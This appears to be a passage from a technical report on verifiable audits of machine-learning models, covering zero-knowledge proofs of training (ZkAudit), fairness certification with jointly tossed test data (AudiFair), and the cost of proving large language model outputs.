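In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) reject joint computation as a way to audit training. They argue that semi-honest security does not suit an audit, because people ask for audits when they do not trust the owner. For malicious security, they roughly estimate that training an eight-layer image network could require up to 5 petabytes of traffic. Sending that much data out of a commercial cloud would cost about $450,000.

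The figures for Arc suggest that the estimate is of the right order of magnitude. With malicious security, each computer sent roughly 25 terabytes during one pass through the training images for the AlexNet variant, a network of similar depth. The full training run had 40 passes, or about 1 petabyte per computer and 3 petabytes for all three. The model has only 3.9 million weights, about 1,800 times fewer than the Llama 2 model in the *TRUCE* test.

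The objection is much weaker for tests of a finished model. At the 9 cents per gigabyte implied by the estimate, the traffic for the Llama 2 test would cost about $18,000. That is a lot for 5,153 one-word answers, but a regulator could afford it for an important question. The *TRUCE* figure is for semi-honest parties, so a test that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues would accept would cost more. The two sides might avoid most of the fees by renting machines in the same data centre, but the cloud company would then hold both shares of every secret.

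## ZkAudit, a proof of how a model was trained

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose ZkAudit as an alternative to joint computation. The model owner trains the model on its own machines and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the model came from a particular secret dataset. Later, it answers auditors' questions about the data and the model with further proofs. Anyone can check these proofs, so the owner doesn't need an auditor whom both it and the public trust.

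Researchers could already prove that a secret model had given a certain answer, and Garg, Goel and colleagues had proved how a logistic regression was trained in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. Proving how a neural network was trained is substantially harder than proving an answer, because training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes. ZkAudit extended proofs of training to models that classify photographs and recommend films, with almost no loss of accuracy.

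### From a dataset to a proof of training

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program runs the model on one or a few examples (the forward pass), works back from the error to find how each weight contributed to it (the backward pass), and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The new weight is w′ = w + η × Δw, where Δw is the suggested change and η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.01.

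The first part of ZkAudit proves that the owner did this correctly:

1. The owner commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments in alphabetical order and publishes the list.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the program goes through the examples.
3. For each batch, the owner proves that it applied gradient descent correctly to the committed examples, starting from the weights that the previous step produced.
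4. The owner publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

Training can start from random weights or from a pretrained public model. If the owner keeps some layers of the public model unchanged, they need to prove only the forward pass for those layers.

The order of the examples needs protection because an owner who controls it may be able to make the model behave differently on particular inputs without anyone noticing, even if every example is harmless. The random numbers that set the order have to appear after the owner has committed to the data, or the owner could arrange the data to suit them. If there is no public source of random numbers, ZkAudit can derive them from the commitments by hashing these in pairs repeatedly until one hash remains. This is weaker in practice because an owner could alter one example slightly, check the resulting order and try again until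 it got an order it liked.

In the second part of ZkAudit, an outsider chooses a function F of the data and the weights. The owner computes F on its own machines and publishes the output, with a proof that the computation used the data and weights it committed to earlier. The proof includes the calculation of the weights' hash, so that the owner can't switch models.

F can be any function a computer can calculate, even one that returns the whole training set, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect that an owner might then decline to take part. As with remote execution, the owner can refuse a question, but it can't answer with an invented number, as was possible in the Dailymotion pilot.

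### Arithmetic as constraints

To prove a computation, the owner first writes every intermediate number into a large secret table. A public list of rules, called constraints, states how the numbers must relate to each other. ZkAudit uses three kinds of rule:

- Two cells must be equal, which carries a result from one part of the table to another.
- Several cells in a row must match an entry in a public lookup table.
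- A polynomial formula over the cells in a row must equal zero.

A row containing 3, 5 and their sum 8, for example, must satisfy z − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> = 0. To prove that c is the larger of a and b, the owner shows that (c − a)(c − b) = 0, so c equals one of them. The owner also shows that c − a and c − b both appear in a lookup table of non-negative numbers, so c can't be the smaller one. The software then encodes the table as polynomials, commits to them and proves that they obey the rules, without revealing any cell.

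The cells hold whole numbers modulo a very large prime, but a model's weights are mostly fractions. ZkAudit therefore multiplies every weight by a scale factor and rounds the result. With a scale factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.0137 becomes 14. The product of two scaled numbers contains the scale factor twice, so the program has to divide by it once. But ordinary division doesn't exist in modular arithmetic. Modulo 101, 7 divided by 2 is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101.

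ZkAudit avoids the problem by checking a quotient instead of calculating it. The owner works out the answer in the ordinary way and writes it into the table, and the constraints test whether it is right. To divide a by c and round to the nearest whole number b, the table must satisfy

2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

If a = 7 and c = 2, the left-hand side is 16, and b = 4 fits with r = 0. Entering b = 3 would require r = 4, which is not below 2c, and entering b = 5 would require r = −4, which is negative. So the only acceptable answer is 4, which is 3.5 rounded up.

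Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe the range check as a requirement that 2c − r appear in a lookup table that starts at 0. Read literally, this would allow r = 4 and therefore the wrong answer b = 3. The table would have to start at 1 to exclude it. The slip does little harm, since it lets the owner choose which way to round only when a fraction is exactly halfway between two whole numbers. But a proof enforces only the constraints that someone wrote down, and a mistake that allowed more wrong answers could let an owner prove something false. Auditors therefore have to review the constraints, much as both sides of an enclave test have to read its code.

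Earlier proof systems rounded every quotient down, which takes less computation to check but can stop a model from learning. Suppose the scale factor is 4,096, the learning rate is 0.01 and the suggested change to a weight is 0.02. The weight should rise by 0.0002, which is 0.82 in scaled units. Rounding down gives 0, so the weight doesn't change, while rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1.

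Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured the effect on three versions of MobileNet, a small image network, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's first five guesses. Rounding to the nearest number raised the smallest version's accuracy by 11.3 points, from 59.1 to 70.4 per cent, and raised the other two by 10.6 and 9.6 points. These figures come from running finished models, and the researchers took them as a sign of how well the models would do in further training.

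ZkAudit modifies softmax, the step that turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the exponentials are 0.5 and 1, the probabilities are one third and two thirds. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, their sum becomes 1,500, and the quotients round to 0 and 1. ZkAudit multiplies the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. Without its improvements to softmax, training failed altogether.

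ZkAudit proves training in rounded arithmetic, so an owner who has already trained a model in the usual way can't add a proof afterwards. The owner has to train again under ZkAudit's rules and deploy the new model. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing proofs for data that must be rounded verify the rounded computation and don't directly verify the exact one. They construct a proof system that always accepts a claimed result within a small distance Δ<sub>0</sub> of the exact value and very probably rejects one further away than a larger distance Δ. This is difficult because every check must tolerate a small error, which a dishonest owner can exploit at each step. Their result is a theorem about a broad class of computations, and nobody has yet used it to prove how a model was trained.

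### Accuracy, time and price

To test ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained versions of MobileNet on three collections of photographs:

| Task | Training images | Accuracy with ZkAudit's arithmetic | Accuracy with ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Recognising 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Recognising 196 types of car | 8,144 | 49.8% | 50.4% |

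The largest loss is 0.7 points. A small film recommender, trained on about 900,000 MovieLens ratings, did as well as its ordinary counterpart. The skin model is wrong more than 60% of the time under either arithmetic, so a valid proof of its training would not make it fit for clinical use.

For the full-sized MobileNet, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 4,096 and 328 seconds with 32,768. Each doubling of the scale factor nearly doubled the time, because more precision requires larger lookup tables. For the film recommender, proving took 3 to 24 seconds per rating. A proof for one image is about 9 kilobytes, and anyone can verify it in about 10 milliseconds.

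Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the training in full but only estimated the cost of proving it, based on a rented Amazon machine at $1.286 an hour. Their lowest estimate for an image model within 1 per cent of ordinary accuracy was $282. They estimated that the next cheapest method would cost $26,637, even without softmax.

Proving training at higher precision on a larger dataset costs much more. At 328 seconds per image, proving a single pass through the 15,557 skin photographs would take one machine 59 days and cost about $1,800, and training usually takes many passes. The owner can shorten the wait by renting more machines, because the training itself is quick and the owner can prove its steps in parallel once it is finished.

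ZkAudit can also cost much less than joint computation. For one image model, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that the proofs would cost $2,417, while the network traffic alone would cost $475,234 in a joint system with semi-honest security.

Long runs are a burden to check. A run with a million separately proved steps would produce about 9 gigabytes of proofs, which would take nearly three hours to verify one after another. Each extra proof also gives a cheat another chance to forge one. If the probability of forging one proof is 2<sup>−128</sup>, the probability of forging at least one of 33 million (about 2<sup>25</sup>) is at most 2<sup>−103</sup>, which is still negligible.

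ZkAudit still requires some trust in how the proof software was set up. The tested version relies on public numbers derived from a secret random value, and anyone who knew that value could forge proofs. More than 75 participants generated the numbers together, and the secret is safe if at least one of them was honest. A variant of the software doesn't need this step but produces larger proofs.

### Measuring censorship with a random sample

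In 2023 Twitter published its recommendation algorithm but kept the weights secret. Fortune (2023) reported that Daniel Kang, one of ZkAudit's designers, responded with a zero-knowledge proof for verifying the algorithm. ZkAudit's censorship audit addresses a related complaint, a user's suspicion that a platform is hiding her posts.

The audit finds out where the model ranks one of her posts among the others. Let p be the share of other posts to which the model gives a lower score. Proving the score of every post on a large platform would be too expensive, so the audit draws N posts at random. If the model scores 540 out of 600 lower than hers, the estimate of p is 90 per cent. A result in statistics called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an estimate is wrong by ε or more:

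Pr(|estimate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2Nε²</sup>.

If the auditor accepts a risk δ of an error that large, setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the number of posts to draw:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For δ = 0.1, the numerator is ln 20, or about 2.996. An error of at most 5 percentage points requires 2.996 / 0.005, or 600 samples after rounding up. An error of at most 1 point requires 2.996 / 0.0002, or 14,979. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these two sample sizes on the film recommender, at a cost of $0.42 and $10.59. The actual errors were smaller, at 1.1 points and 0.1 points, because the formula allows for the worst case.

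Five times the precision costs 25 times as much. Greater certainty adds less to the cost, since reducing the risk δ from 10 to 1 per cent would raise the larger sample to 26,492, at a cost of about $19. The number of samples doesn't depend on how many posts the platform holds, so the method suits very large platforms. Small platforms don't need to sample. MovieLens, for example, contains only 3,706 films, so an owner could prove the complete ranking for one user for less than $3 at the same price per score.

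These prices leave out the proof of training that has to come first. They also apply to a model with about a million weights, far fewer than a large platform would probably use.

If the audit puts the user's post at 90 per cent but almost none of her followers see it, something other than the model may be holding it back, such as a list of blocked accounts that the platform applies after the ranking. The audit can't detect such a list. If the audit puts the post at 5 per cent, the user learns that the model ranks it low but not whether anyone intended this.

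The result also depends on what the platform feeds into the model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that the auditor needs separate evidence that the records are genuine and that the platform correctly converted them into the model's input. They suggest combining ZkAudit with existing proof systems for database queries and ordinary programs. The sample of posts also has to be chosen using public randomness, because an owner who chose the posts could raise or lower the result.

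### Training twice to compare

A counterfactual audit tests what a system would have recommended if something about it had been different. For example, a regulator might want to know how the recommendations would change if the owner left out the ratings of one group of users. The owner proves two training runs, one with the change and one without, and the audit compares the resulting models.

On MovieLens this cost $8,456, nearly all of it for the proofs of training. That would pay for about nine months of computing on one machine at its hourly price. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues calculate that the cost is 0.07 per cent of that of the average financial audit of a large American company, which is about $13 million. The comparison favours ZkAudit, because a financial audit covers an entire company rather than a small film recommender.

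### Copyright and the works that are missing from the list

The copyright audit was cheaper, at $108 for the 1,020 flower photographs. A network reduces each training image to a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. The owner then proves that no training image has features similar to those of the rightsholder's picture. An audit that counts the training examples from each demographic group costs the same, but its result holds only for the data the owner supplied.

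The price works out at about 10 cents per training image, so the same audit of a billion images would cost roughly $100 million.

Suppose a photographer asks whether a company trained its model on her picture, and the company wants to hide that it did. If it left the picture out of the published commitments, it couldn't prove the training steps that used the picture, because every step has to use committed examples. To get a complete set of valid proofs, it would have to train a model without the picture.

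This safeguard covers only the training that the company proved. If the company started from a public model, the commitments don't include the data used to train that model, which may include the photographer's picture. The tests of ZkAudit have the same limit, since they measured further training of existing image models. As with any audit of a committed model, the company could serve customers a different one unless it also proved that each answer came from the committed model.

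An altered copy is harder to detect. The company could crop, mirror or recolour the picture, commit to the altered version and train on it. Every proof would be valid, but the audit would find no match if the alteration had changed the features enough. A lower similarity threshold would catch more altered copies but would also flag other people's photographs of the same kind of flower. The company could also train on images generated by a second model that had learned from the photographer's work, and those might not closely resemble any of her pictures.

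Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data, as one of ZkAudit's two major limitations. The proofs establish what the owner did with the committed examples, but not where the examples came from. A stricter audit could reverse the test by having rightsholders commit to a list of the works they have licensed and the owner prove that every training example is on it. An altered picture would then fail because it would match no entry. This could work for a bank that trains only on authorised customer records, but is unlikely to work for a company that collects its images from the open web.

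Rightsholders can also test a model from outside, without the owner's proofs. Language models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, and membership inference uses this to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that such tests can't convince a judge, because nobody can reliably establish how often they give a false positive. Measuring this would require comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data. Texts published after the training can't have been in the data, but they differ from the older ones in other ways.

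*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that failing to detect a dataset is also not evidence that the developer left it out. It proposes PRISM, a statistical test for showing that a dataset was not used, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. The test reliably recognised unused datasets in the paper's experiments. Unlike ZkAudit, it works on finished models whose owners never committed to anything, but it gives statistical evidence instead of a proof.

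### What outsiders learn

ZkAudit's other major limitation is that it hides the weights but reveals the architecture, because the public constraints describe every operation in the model. Anyone who checked a proof could therefore learn the kind of details that Anthropic withheld even from METR's embedded team. The model's owner could show the proofs only to an auditor bound by a non-disclosure agreement, but would then again need an auditor whom both sides trust.

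The list of commitments also reveals how many examples the owner trained on. As with other repeated queries, thousands of copyright audits would gradually reveal which works are in the dataset, so someone has to limit what people may ask and how often.

### Other proofs of training

Before ZkAudit, *zkDL* (2023) could already prove a training step for an eight-layer neural network with 10 million weights in less than a second. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, zkDL left out softmax and used a simpler measure of error in training.

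They make the same criticism of Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), at about the same time as ZkAudit. Kaizen keeps proofs from accumulating by making the proof of each step also cover the proof of the steps before it, so only the latest one needs checking. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, whether the training had ten steps or a million. The owner needs about 15 minutes of computing per step to produce it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect that a related technique called folding could reduce ZkAudit's costs by a factor of ten or more, but they have not built it.

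Owners can also influence a model through the random numbers at the start of training. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, warn that an owner who picks the random seed can bias the model even if it then trains correctly. ZkAudit's public randomness prevents the owner from choosing the order of the training data, and it could be used to set the starting weights too. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the finished weights lie within a certain distance of the mathematically best ones, regardless of how they were trained. The size of this statement doesn't grow with the number of training steps. However, the approach makes sense only for convex problems such as logistic regression, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is merely the best in its neighbourhood, so it doesn't suit neural networks.

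*ZKBoost* (2026) extends proofs of training to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. For language models, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides proofs for a limited kind of further training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts small matrices added to them.

The following figures are for one training step. The models, the number of examples per step and the hardware all differ, so they give only a rough idea of progress:

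| Work | Model | Examples per step | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | 64 | under 1 s | not compared here |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet, highest precision | 1 | 328 s | 0.01 s |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, an image network, 10 million weights | 16 | 15 min | 0.13 s for the whole run |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 1 | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |

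*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that the VGG-11 in these tests was a simplified version of the original network. It also presents an alternative that takes much less computation, in which an auditor repeats the training and compares the results, but the auditor has to see the data.

For the slowest language model in the table, proofs and commitments together take over 13 minutes per example, so a short round of further training on 1,000 examples would occupy one GPU for about nine days. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every step at this scale. Their "proof of training" instead covers only how well the finished model does on sequences the auditor chooses after the owner has committed to the weights, so it would not show a photographer or publisher which works the owner had trained on.

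## AudiFair, a fairness certificate on test data neither side can manipulate

Any certificate of accuracy or fairness needs the order used in *zkLLMPoT*, where the model is fixed before the test cases are chosen. A zero-knowledge proof ties a result to one model and one set of test cases, and gives no information about other cases.

Suppose an insurer proves that its secret model decides at least 9,200 of 10,000 past claims correctly. If the insurer had those claims before it committed to the model, it could have trained the model to reproduce the correct decisions. The proof would be valid, but the model could still reject many justified claims from new customers.

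Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to a model that passes its audit but behaves differently in use. They do not dispute the cryptography, but the proofs cover only a fixed set of cases, and an auditor wants to know how the model will treat people outside that set.

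*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairness audit that closes this gap. The owner commits to the model before the owner and the auditor generate the test data together. Three of the five researchers also worked on the study of the nine schemes. Two of those three work at the bank J.P. Morgan, whose own models could one day face such audits.

### Demographic parity

Before anyone can prove that a model is fair, someone has to define fairness as a calculation. One of the most basic definitions is demographic parity, which compares how often a model decides in favour of people from two groups. Let S<sub>0</sub> and S<sub>1</sub> be the test applicants from the two groups, and n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> their numbers. Let h(x) be 1 if the model approves applicant x and 0 if it does not. The parity gap is

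Δ = | (1/n<sub>0</sub>) Σ<sub>x∈S<sub>0</sub></sub> h(x) − (1/n<sub>1</sub>) Σ<sub>x∈S<sub>1</sub></sub> h(x) |.

Suppose a bank tests its loan model on 6,000 men and 4,000 women. The model approves 3,900 of the men, or 65 per cent, and 2,480 of the women, or 62 per cent. The gap is 3 percentage points, so the model passes if the regulator allows up to 5.

A proof of this result can avoid division, which is awkward in the modular arithmetic that such proofs use. Multiplying everything by n<sub>0</sub> × n<sub>1</sub> turns the two approval rates into 3,900 × 4,000 and 2,480 × 6,000, which differ by 720,000. The regulator's limit becomes 0.05 × 6,000 × 4,000, or 1,200,000. The bank proves that the difference is no larger than the limit, and the regulator doesn't have to learn the size of the gap.

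### Tossing coins for the test data

AudiFair combines commitments, joint coin tossing and zero-knowledge proofs:

1. The owner commits to the finished model and can no longer change it.
2. The owner and the auditor toss coins together, and the outcome determines the test data.
3. The owner runs the committed model on these data and proves the fairness result in zero knowledge.

An owner and an auditor who distrust each other can use a commitment to generate a random number over a network. For a number from 0 to 99, the owner might pick 62 and publish a commitment to it. The auditor then announces 75, the owner opens the commitment to reveal 62, and both add the numbers modulo 100 to get 37. The commitment hides the owner's number until the auditor has chosen and prevents the owner from changing it afterward, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

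Real protocols use much longer numbers. A public program can expand one such number into as many random choices as a test needs, such as which records to draw from a large pool or what details to give artificial applicants.

The owner learns the result a moment before the auditor does, and could refuse to open the commitment if it dislikes the result. The auditor therefore has to treat a refusal as a failed audit.

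Luck and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in which the auditor alone draws the test cases after receiving the commitment, which is enough to stop a dishonest owner. But the owner must trust the auditor not to pick strange cases that would make a good model fail, and the public must trust an auditor friendly to the owner not to pick easy ones. Joint coin tossing prevents either side from choosing the cases alone. If the two colluded, they could agree on their numbers in advance, so a certificate meant to convince the public would be stronger with a source of random numbers that neither controls, like the one ZkAudit uses to set the order of the training data.

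### Why the model has to come first

Hoeffding's inequality, which determined the sample sizes in ZkAudit's censorship audit, holds only if the test cases are independent of the model. With 10,000 fresh cases, the measured accuracy is then within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. If the owner knew the cases before it fixed the model, there is no such guarantee, however many cases the test contains. The owner could have fitted the model to those cases, just as someone who has already seen ten coin tosses can write down every result correctly, while someone guessing beforehand has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

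The pass mark also has to allow for chance. If the insurer's model is right in exactly 92 per cent of all claims, it will miss a pass mark of 9,200 out of 10,000 about half the time. Luck and colleagues therefore add a tolerance. With 10,000 cases and a tolerance of 2 points, the regulator would set the pass mark at 90 per cent. A model with a true accuracy of 92 per cent then has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, and a model below 88 per cent has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of passing. With 40,000 cases, a tolerance of 1 point gives the same certainty.

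To guarantee a true accuracy of at least 92 per cent with 10,000 cases, a regulator would have to set the pass mark at 94 per cent. An honest insurer would then want a model that is 96 per cent accurate before risking the audit.

The parity gap is harder to measure than accuracy because both approval rates are uncertain. For the bank's 6,000 men and 4,000 women, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 2.8 points at 95 per cent confidence. The measured gap was 3 points, so the true gap could be as high as 5.8 points, which is above the regulator's limit. The auditor would need about 74,000 cases, half from each group, to measure the gap to within 1 point.

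The margin is wider when one group is small. If only 500 of the 10,000 test applicants belonged to one of the groups, it would be 6.2 points. The auditor can avoid this by drawing extra cases from the smaller group, provided the pool contains enough of them. This does not distort the result, because demographic parity compares rates calculated separately for each group.

An owner whose model fails may adjust it and try again. Each attempt needs new test cases, since the owner has seen the old ones. Repeated attempts also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. If its chance of passing were 0.1 per cent per attempt, its chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts would be almost 10 per cent, so the auditor should keep a public record of failures.

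### Time to prove

Masserova and colleagues tested an XGBoost model with 100 decision trees of depth 3 on 10,000 samples with 10 features each. Generating the proof took 42 seconds, and verifying it took 2 seconds. Each sample passes through at most three comparisons per tree, so the whole test takes up to 3 million comparisons. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of samples, generating a proof for 74,000 samples would take about five minutes.

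These times are short enough for practical use. Luck and colleagues name loan approval and fraud detection as typical tasks for decision trees, so a proof that works only for decision trees could still cover important decisions. However, a bank's model may well have more trees and many more than 10 features, which would make its proof take longer.

Masserova and colleagues also evaluated AudiFair on single decision trees and neural networks, and conclude that the approach is practical. The XGBoost time is a poor guide to the time for neural networks, because a network requires far more calculation per case. A fully connected network with a million weights would need about 10 billion multiplications for the same 10,000 cases.

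Other fairness proofs have reached much larger networks. *FairZK* (2025) reports a proof for a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. It calculates an upper limit on unfairness from the network's weights and aggregate information about the inputs. This requires no test set, so the owner can't fit the model to one. However, the result depends on the accuracy of the aggregate information, and the limit may be much higher than the actual gap, so a fair network could fail.

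Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) tested *OATH* on networks with up to 42.5 million weights. *OATH* also checks fairness on the queries real customers send.

### Where fresh cases come from

Joint coin tossing guarantees a random draw from the pool, but it doesn't ensure that the pool resembles the people who will apply for loans. A random draw also doesn't help if the pool is small and public. A bank that has seen all 50,000 records in a pool can fit its model to all of them, whichever 10,000 the coins select. To prevent this, the pool must be too large for the bank to fit its model to every record, or the auditor must keep the pool secret until the bank has committed to its model.

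A program that generates artificial applicants can supply an unlimited number of cases, but the sampling guarantee then applies only to artificial applicants. A bank that knows the program could train its model to treat them fairly, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test and lowered emissions during it. An honest bank's results could also mislead, since the Oxford experiments described earlier found that synthetic data tend to hide disparities.

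Real records avoid these problems, but the auditor may not know what a realistic sample looks like. *P2NIA*, a proposal for auditing online platforms, points out that auditors who don't know how a platform's data are distributed get biased estimates. The platform knows the distribution, but it has an interest in the result. For example, a bank that supplied the records for its own audit could leave out the districts where its model does badly.

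Demographic parity is easier to test on fresh cases than accuracy is. To check demographic parity, the auditor needs the applicants' details and their group, but not the correct answers. Testing a loan model's accuracy also requires knowing who repaid, which may take years to find out for a loan granted this month. By then the records are old, and the bank may have trained on them.

Applicants' demographic groups can also be hard to obtain, because many organisations don't record race or disability. A government agency may have the records but be unable to share them. xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) describes a demonstration, built in connection with the US Census Bureau, of how to check a model for demographic disparities without access to the sensitive data.

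A test set from any source loses its value once the model's owner has seen it. Luck and colleagues list three ways to deal with this. Auditors can collect new data regularly, hide the data during the audit with secure multi-party computation, or keep auditing the model on real users' data after its release.

Hiding the test data would let an auditor use them more than once. In an early scheme for certifying fairness, Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020) considered both test data that only the tester knows and test data that the model's creator knows in advance. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) hides both the audit data and the model by joint computation, which requires heavy network traffic. Repeated use still isn't entirely safe, because the model's owner can learn a little about the hidden cases from each published result.

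When an audit uses real users' data, there is no doubt that the cases are realistic. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later version of *OATH*, argues that a certificate based on a static dataset is unreliable because the population may change and the provider may cheat. Its system certifies the model on a calibration dataset, then also assesses fairness on customers' queries, which it keeps confidential.

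An audit on live data finds unfair decisions only after some customers have received them. It also requires each customer's group membership, which customers may not want to disclose. AudiFair certifies a model before anyone uses it and needs no data from real users, but its certificate can go out of date. If a recession changes who applies for loans, the gap between groups may be larger among the new applicants than it was in the test.

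### Who chooses the measure

A model can satisfy demographic parity and still treat one group badly. The bank in the example could assess men carefully and approve 65 per cent of them, then approve 62 per cent of women by lottery. The gap would be 3 points, so the bank would pass. Many women who could repay would be refused, and others would receive loans they couldn't afford.

A model that makes no mistakes can also fail this measure. If 70 per cent of the male applicants and 60 per cent of the female applicants would repay their loans, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would have a gap of 10 percentage points. Whether that gap should count as unfair depends on why the repayment rates differ, which could be because employers pay women less, and on whether the bank should make up for the difference.

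A regulator could instead compare approval rates only among applicants who would repay. The perfect model would pass this test, and the lottery would probably fail it. But nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the test has to rely on people who received loans, whom an earlier model or loan officer selected. Some people prefer individual fairness, the measure in Arc's fairness audit, but it requires someone to decide which applicants count as similar.

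The result also depends on which groups are compared. A model that refuses every woman over 60 can still achieve parity between men and women by approving more women under 60. An auditor who suspects this has to test older women as a separate group, which requires a larger sample.

Cryptography can enforce any of these definitions but gives no reason to prefer one. If the owner chooses the measure, it can calculate several privately and request a certificate for one its model passes. The auditor or a regulator should therefore set the measure, the groups and the limit before the audit, and the certificate should state all three, because a customer learns very little from the word "fair" alone.

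### From the certificate to the customer

As with ZkAudit, the owner has to show that the model serving customers is the one that was checked. Luck and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment, perhaps with the auditor's signature, and proving with each decision that the answer came from the committed model. This adds computation to every decision, whereas the fairness proof is computed only once.

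Like a platform's list of blocked accounts, a bank's rule that rejects certain postcodes before applications reach the model would fall outside these proofs. To cover it, the bank has to include the rule in the committed program and test the rule and model together. If staff can overrule the model, an auditor would have to check the bank's actual lending records for disparities.

Every change to the model also requires a new commitment, a new audit and new test data. A bank that retrained its model weekly would need 52 certificates a year and, at 10,000 cases each, 520,000 new test cases.

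## The cost of proving what a large language model did, and recomputing samples instead

AudiFair can certify a set of decision trees in under a minute. Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, which do far more arithmetic than decision trees and write text instead of answering yes or no. Their owners advertise them with benchmark scores that outsiders usually cannot verify.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) proposes that a model's owner commit to its weights, run it on a benchmark, and publish the score with zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the owner. The proofs show that the committed model gave the answers behind the score, so readers can check the score without seeing the weights or rerunning the benchmark. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats this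 as foundational work on proving a model's output.

A proven score can still mislead, since the questions may have been in the model's training data. The method also works better for benchmarks that a program can grade, such as multiple-choice tests, because the owner can include the grading in the proof. If people grade the answers, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini test, a proof can establish what the model wrote but not whether it was dangerous.

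### Why language models are expensive to prove

A typical language model with 7 billion weights does at least 7 billion multiplications for each token, or about 2 trillion for a 300-token answer. To prove that the model produced the answer, the owner has to record the intermediate results, as in ZkAudit. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts this record at about 600 billion numbers for one text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion weights. That is too much to hold in a computer's memory at once.

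Most of the multiplications belong to products of two large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a shortcut for proving these. Let Y be the claimed product of X and W, let b be the number of columns in W, and count rows and columns from 0. For a random number z, a correct product satisfies

Σ<sub>i,j</sub> z<sup>ib+j</sup> Y<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> (Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sup>ib</sup> X<sub>i,k</sub>) (Σ<sub>j</sub> z<sup>j</sup> W<sub>k,j</sub>).

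Suppose X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With z = 10, the left side is 19 + 220 + 4,300 + 50,000 = 54,539, and the right side is 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539. If the owner had entered 44 instead of 43, the left side would be 54,639 and the check would fail. If the owner has to fix Y before learning z, and z comes from a large enough range, a wrong product is very unlikely to pass.

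*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses this shortcut on the product of a 24 × 7,168 matrix and a 7,168 × 512 matrix, reducing the number of constraints from about 88 million to roughly 4 million.

The other steps have no such shortcut. For softmax, which language models also use to calculate how much each token affects the processing of the others, the owner must use lookup tables. In tests by Liang and colleagues on four models with just over a billion weights, softmax took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for a 512-token text.

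As with ZkAudit, the owner has to serve a whole-number version of the model, which may give different answers from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. These differences matter less for complete tasks. The converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

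### Proving times up to 400 billion weights

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights "computationally prohibitive". Two systems published in November, Solberg's and FlashProve, make that judgement out of date, at least for audits of short texts. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

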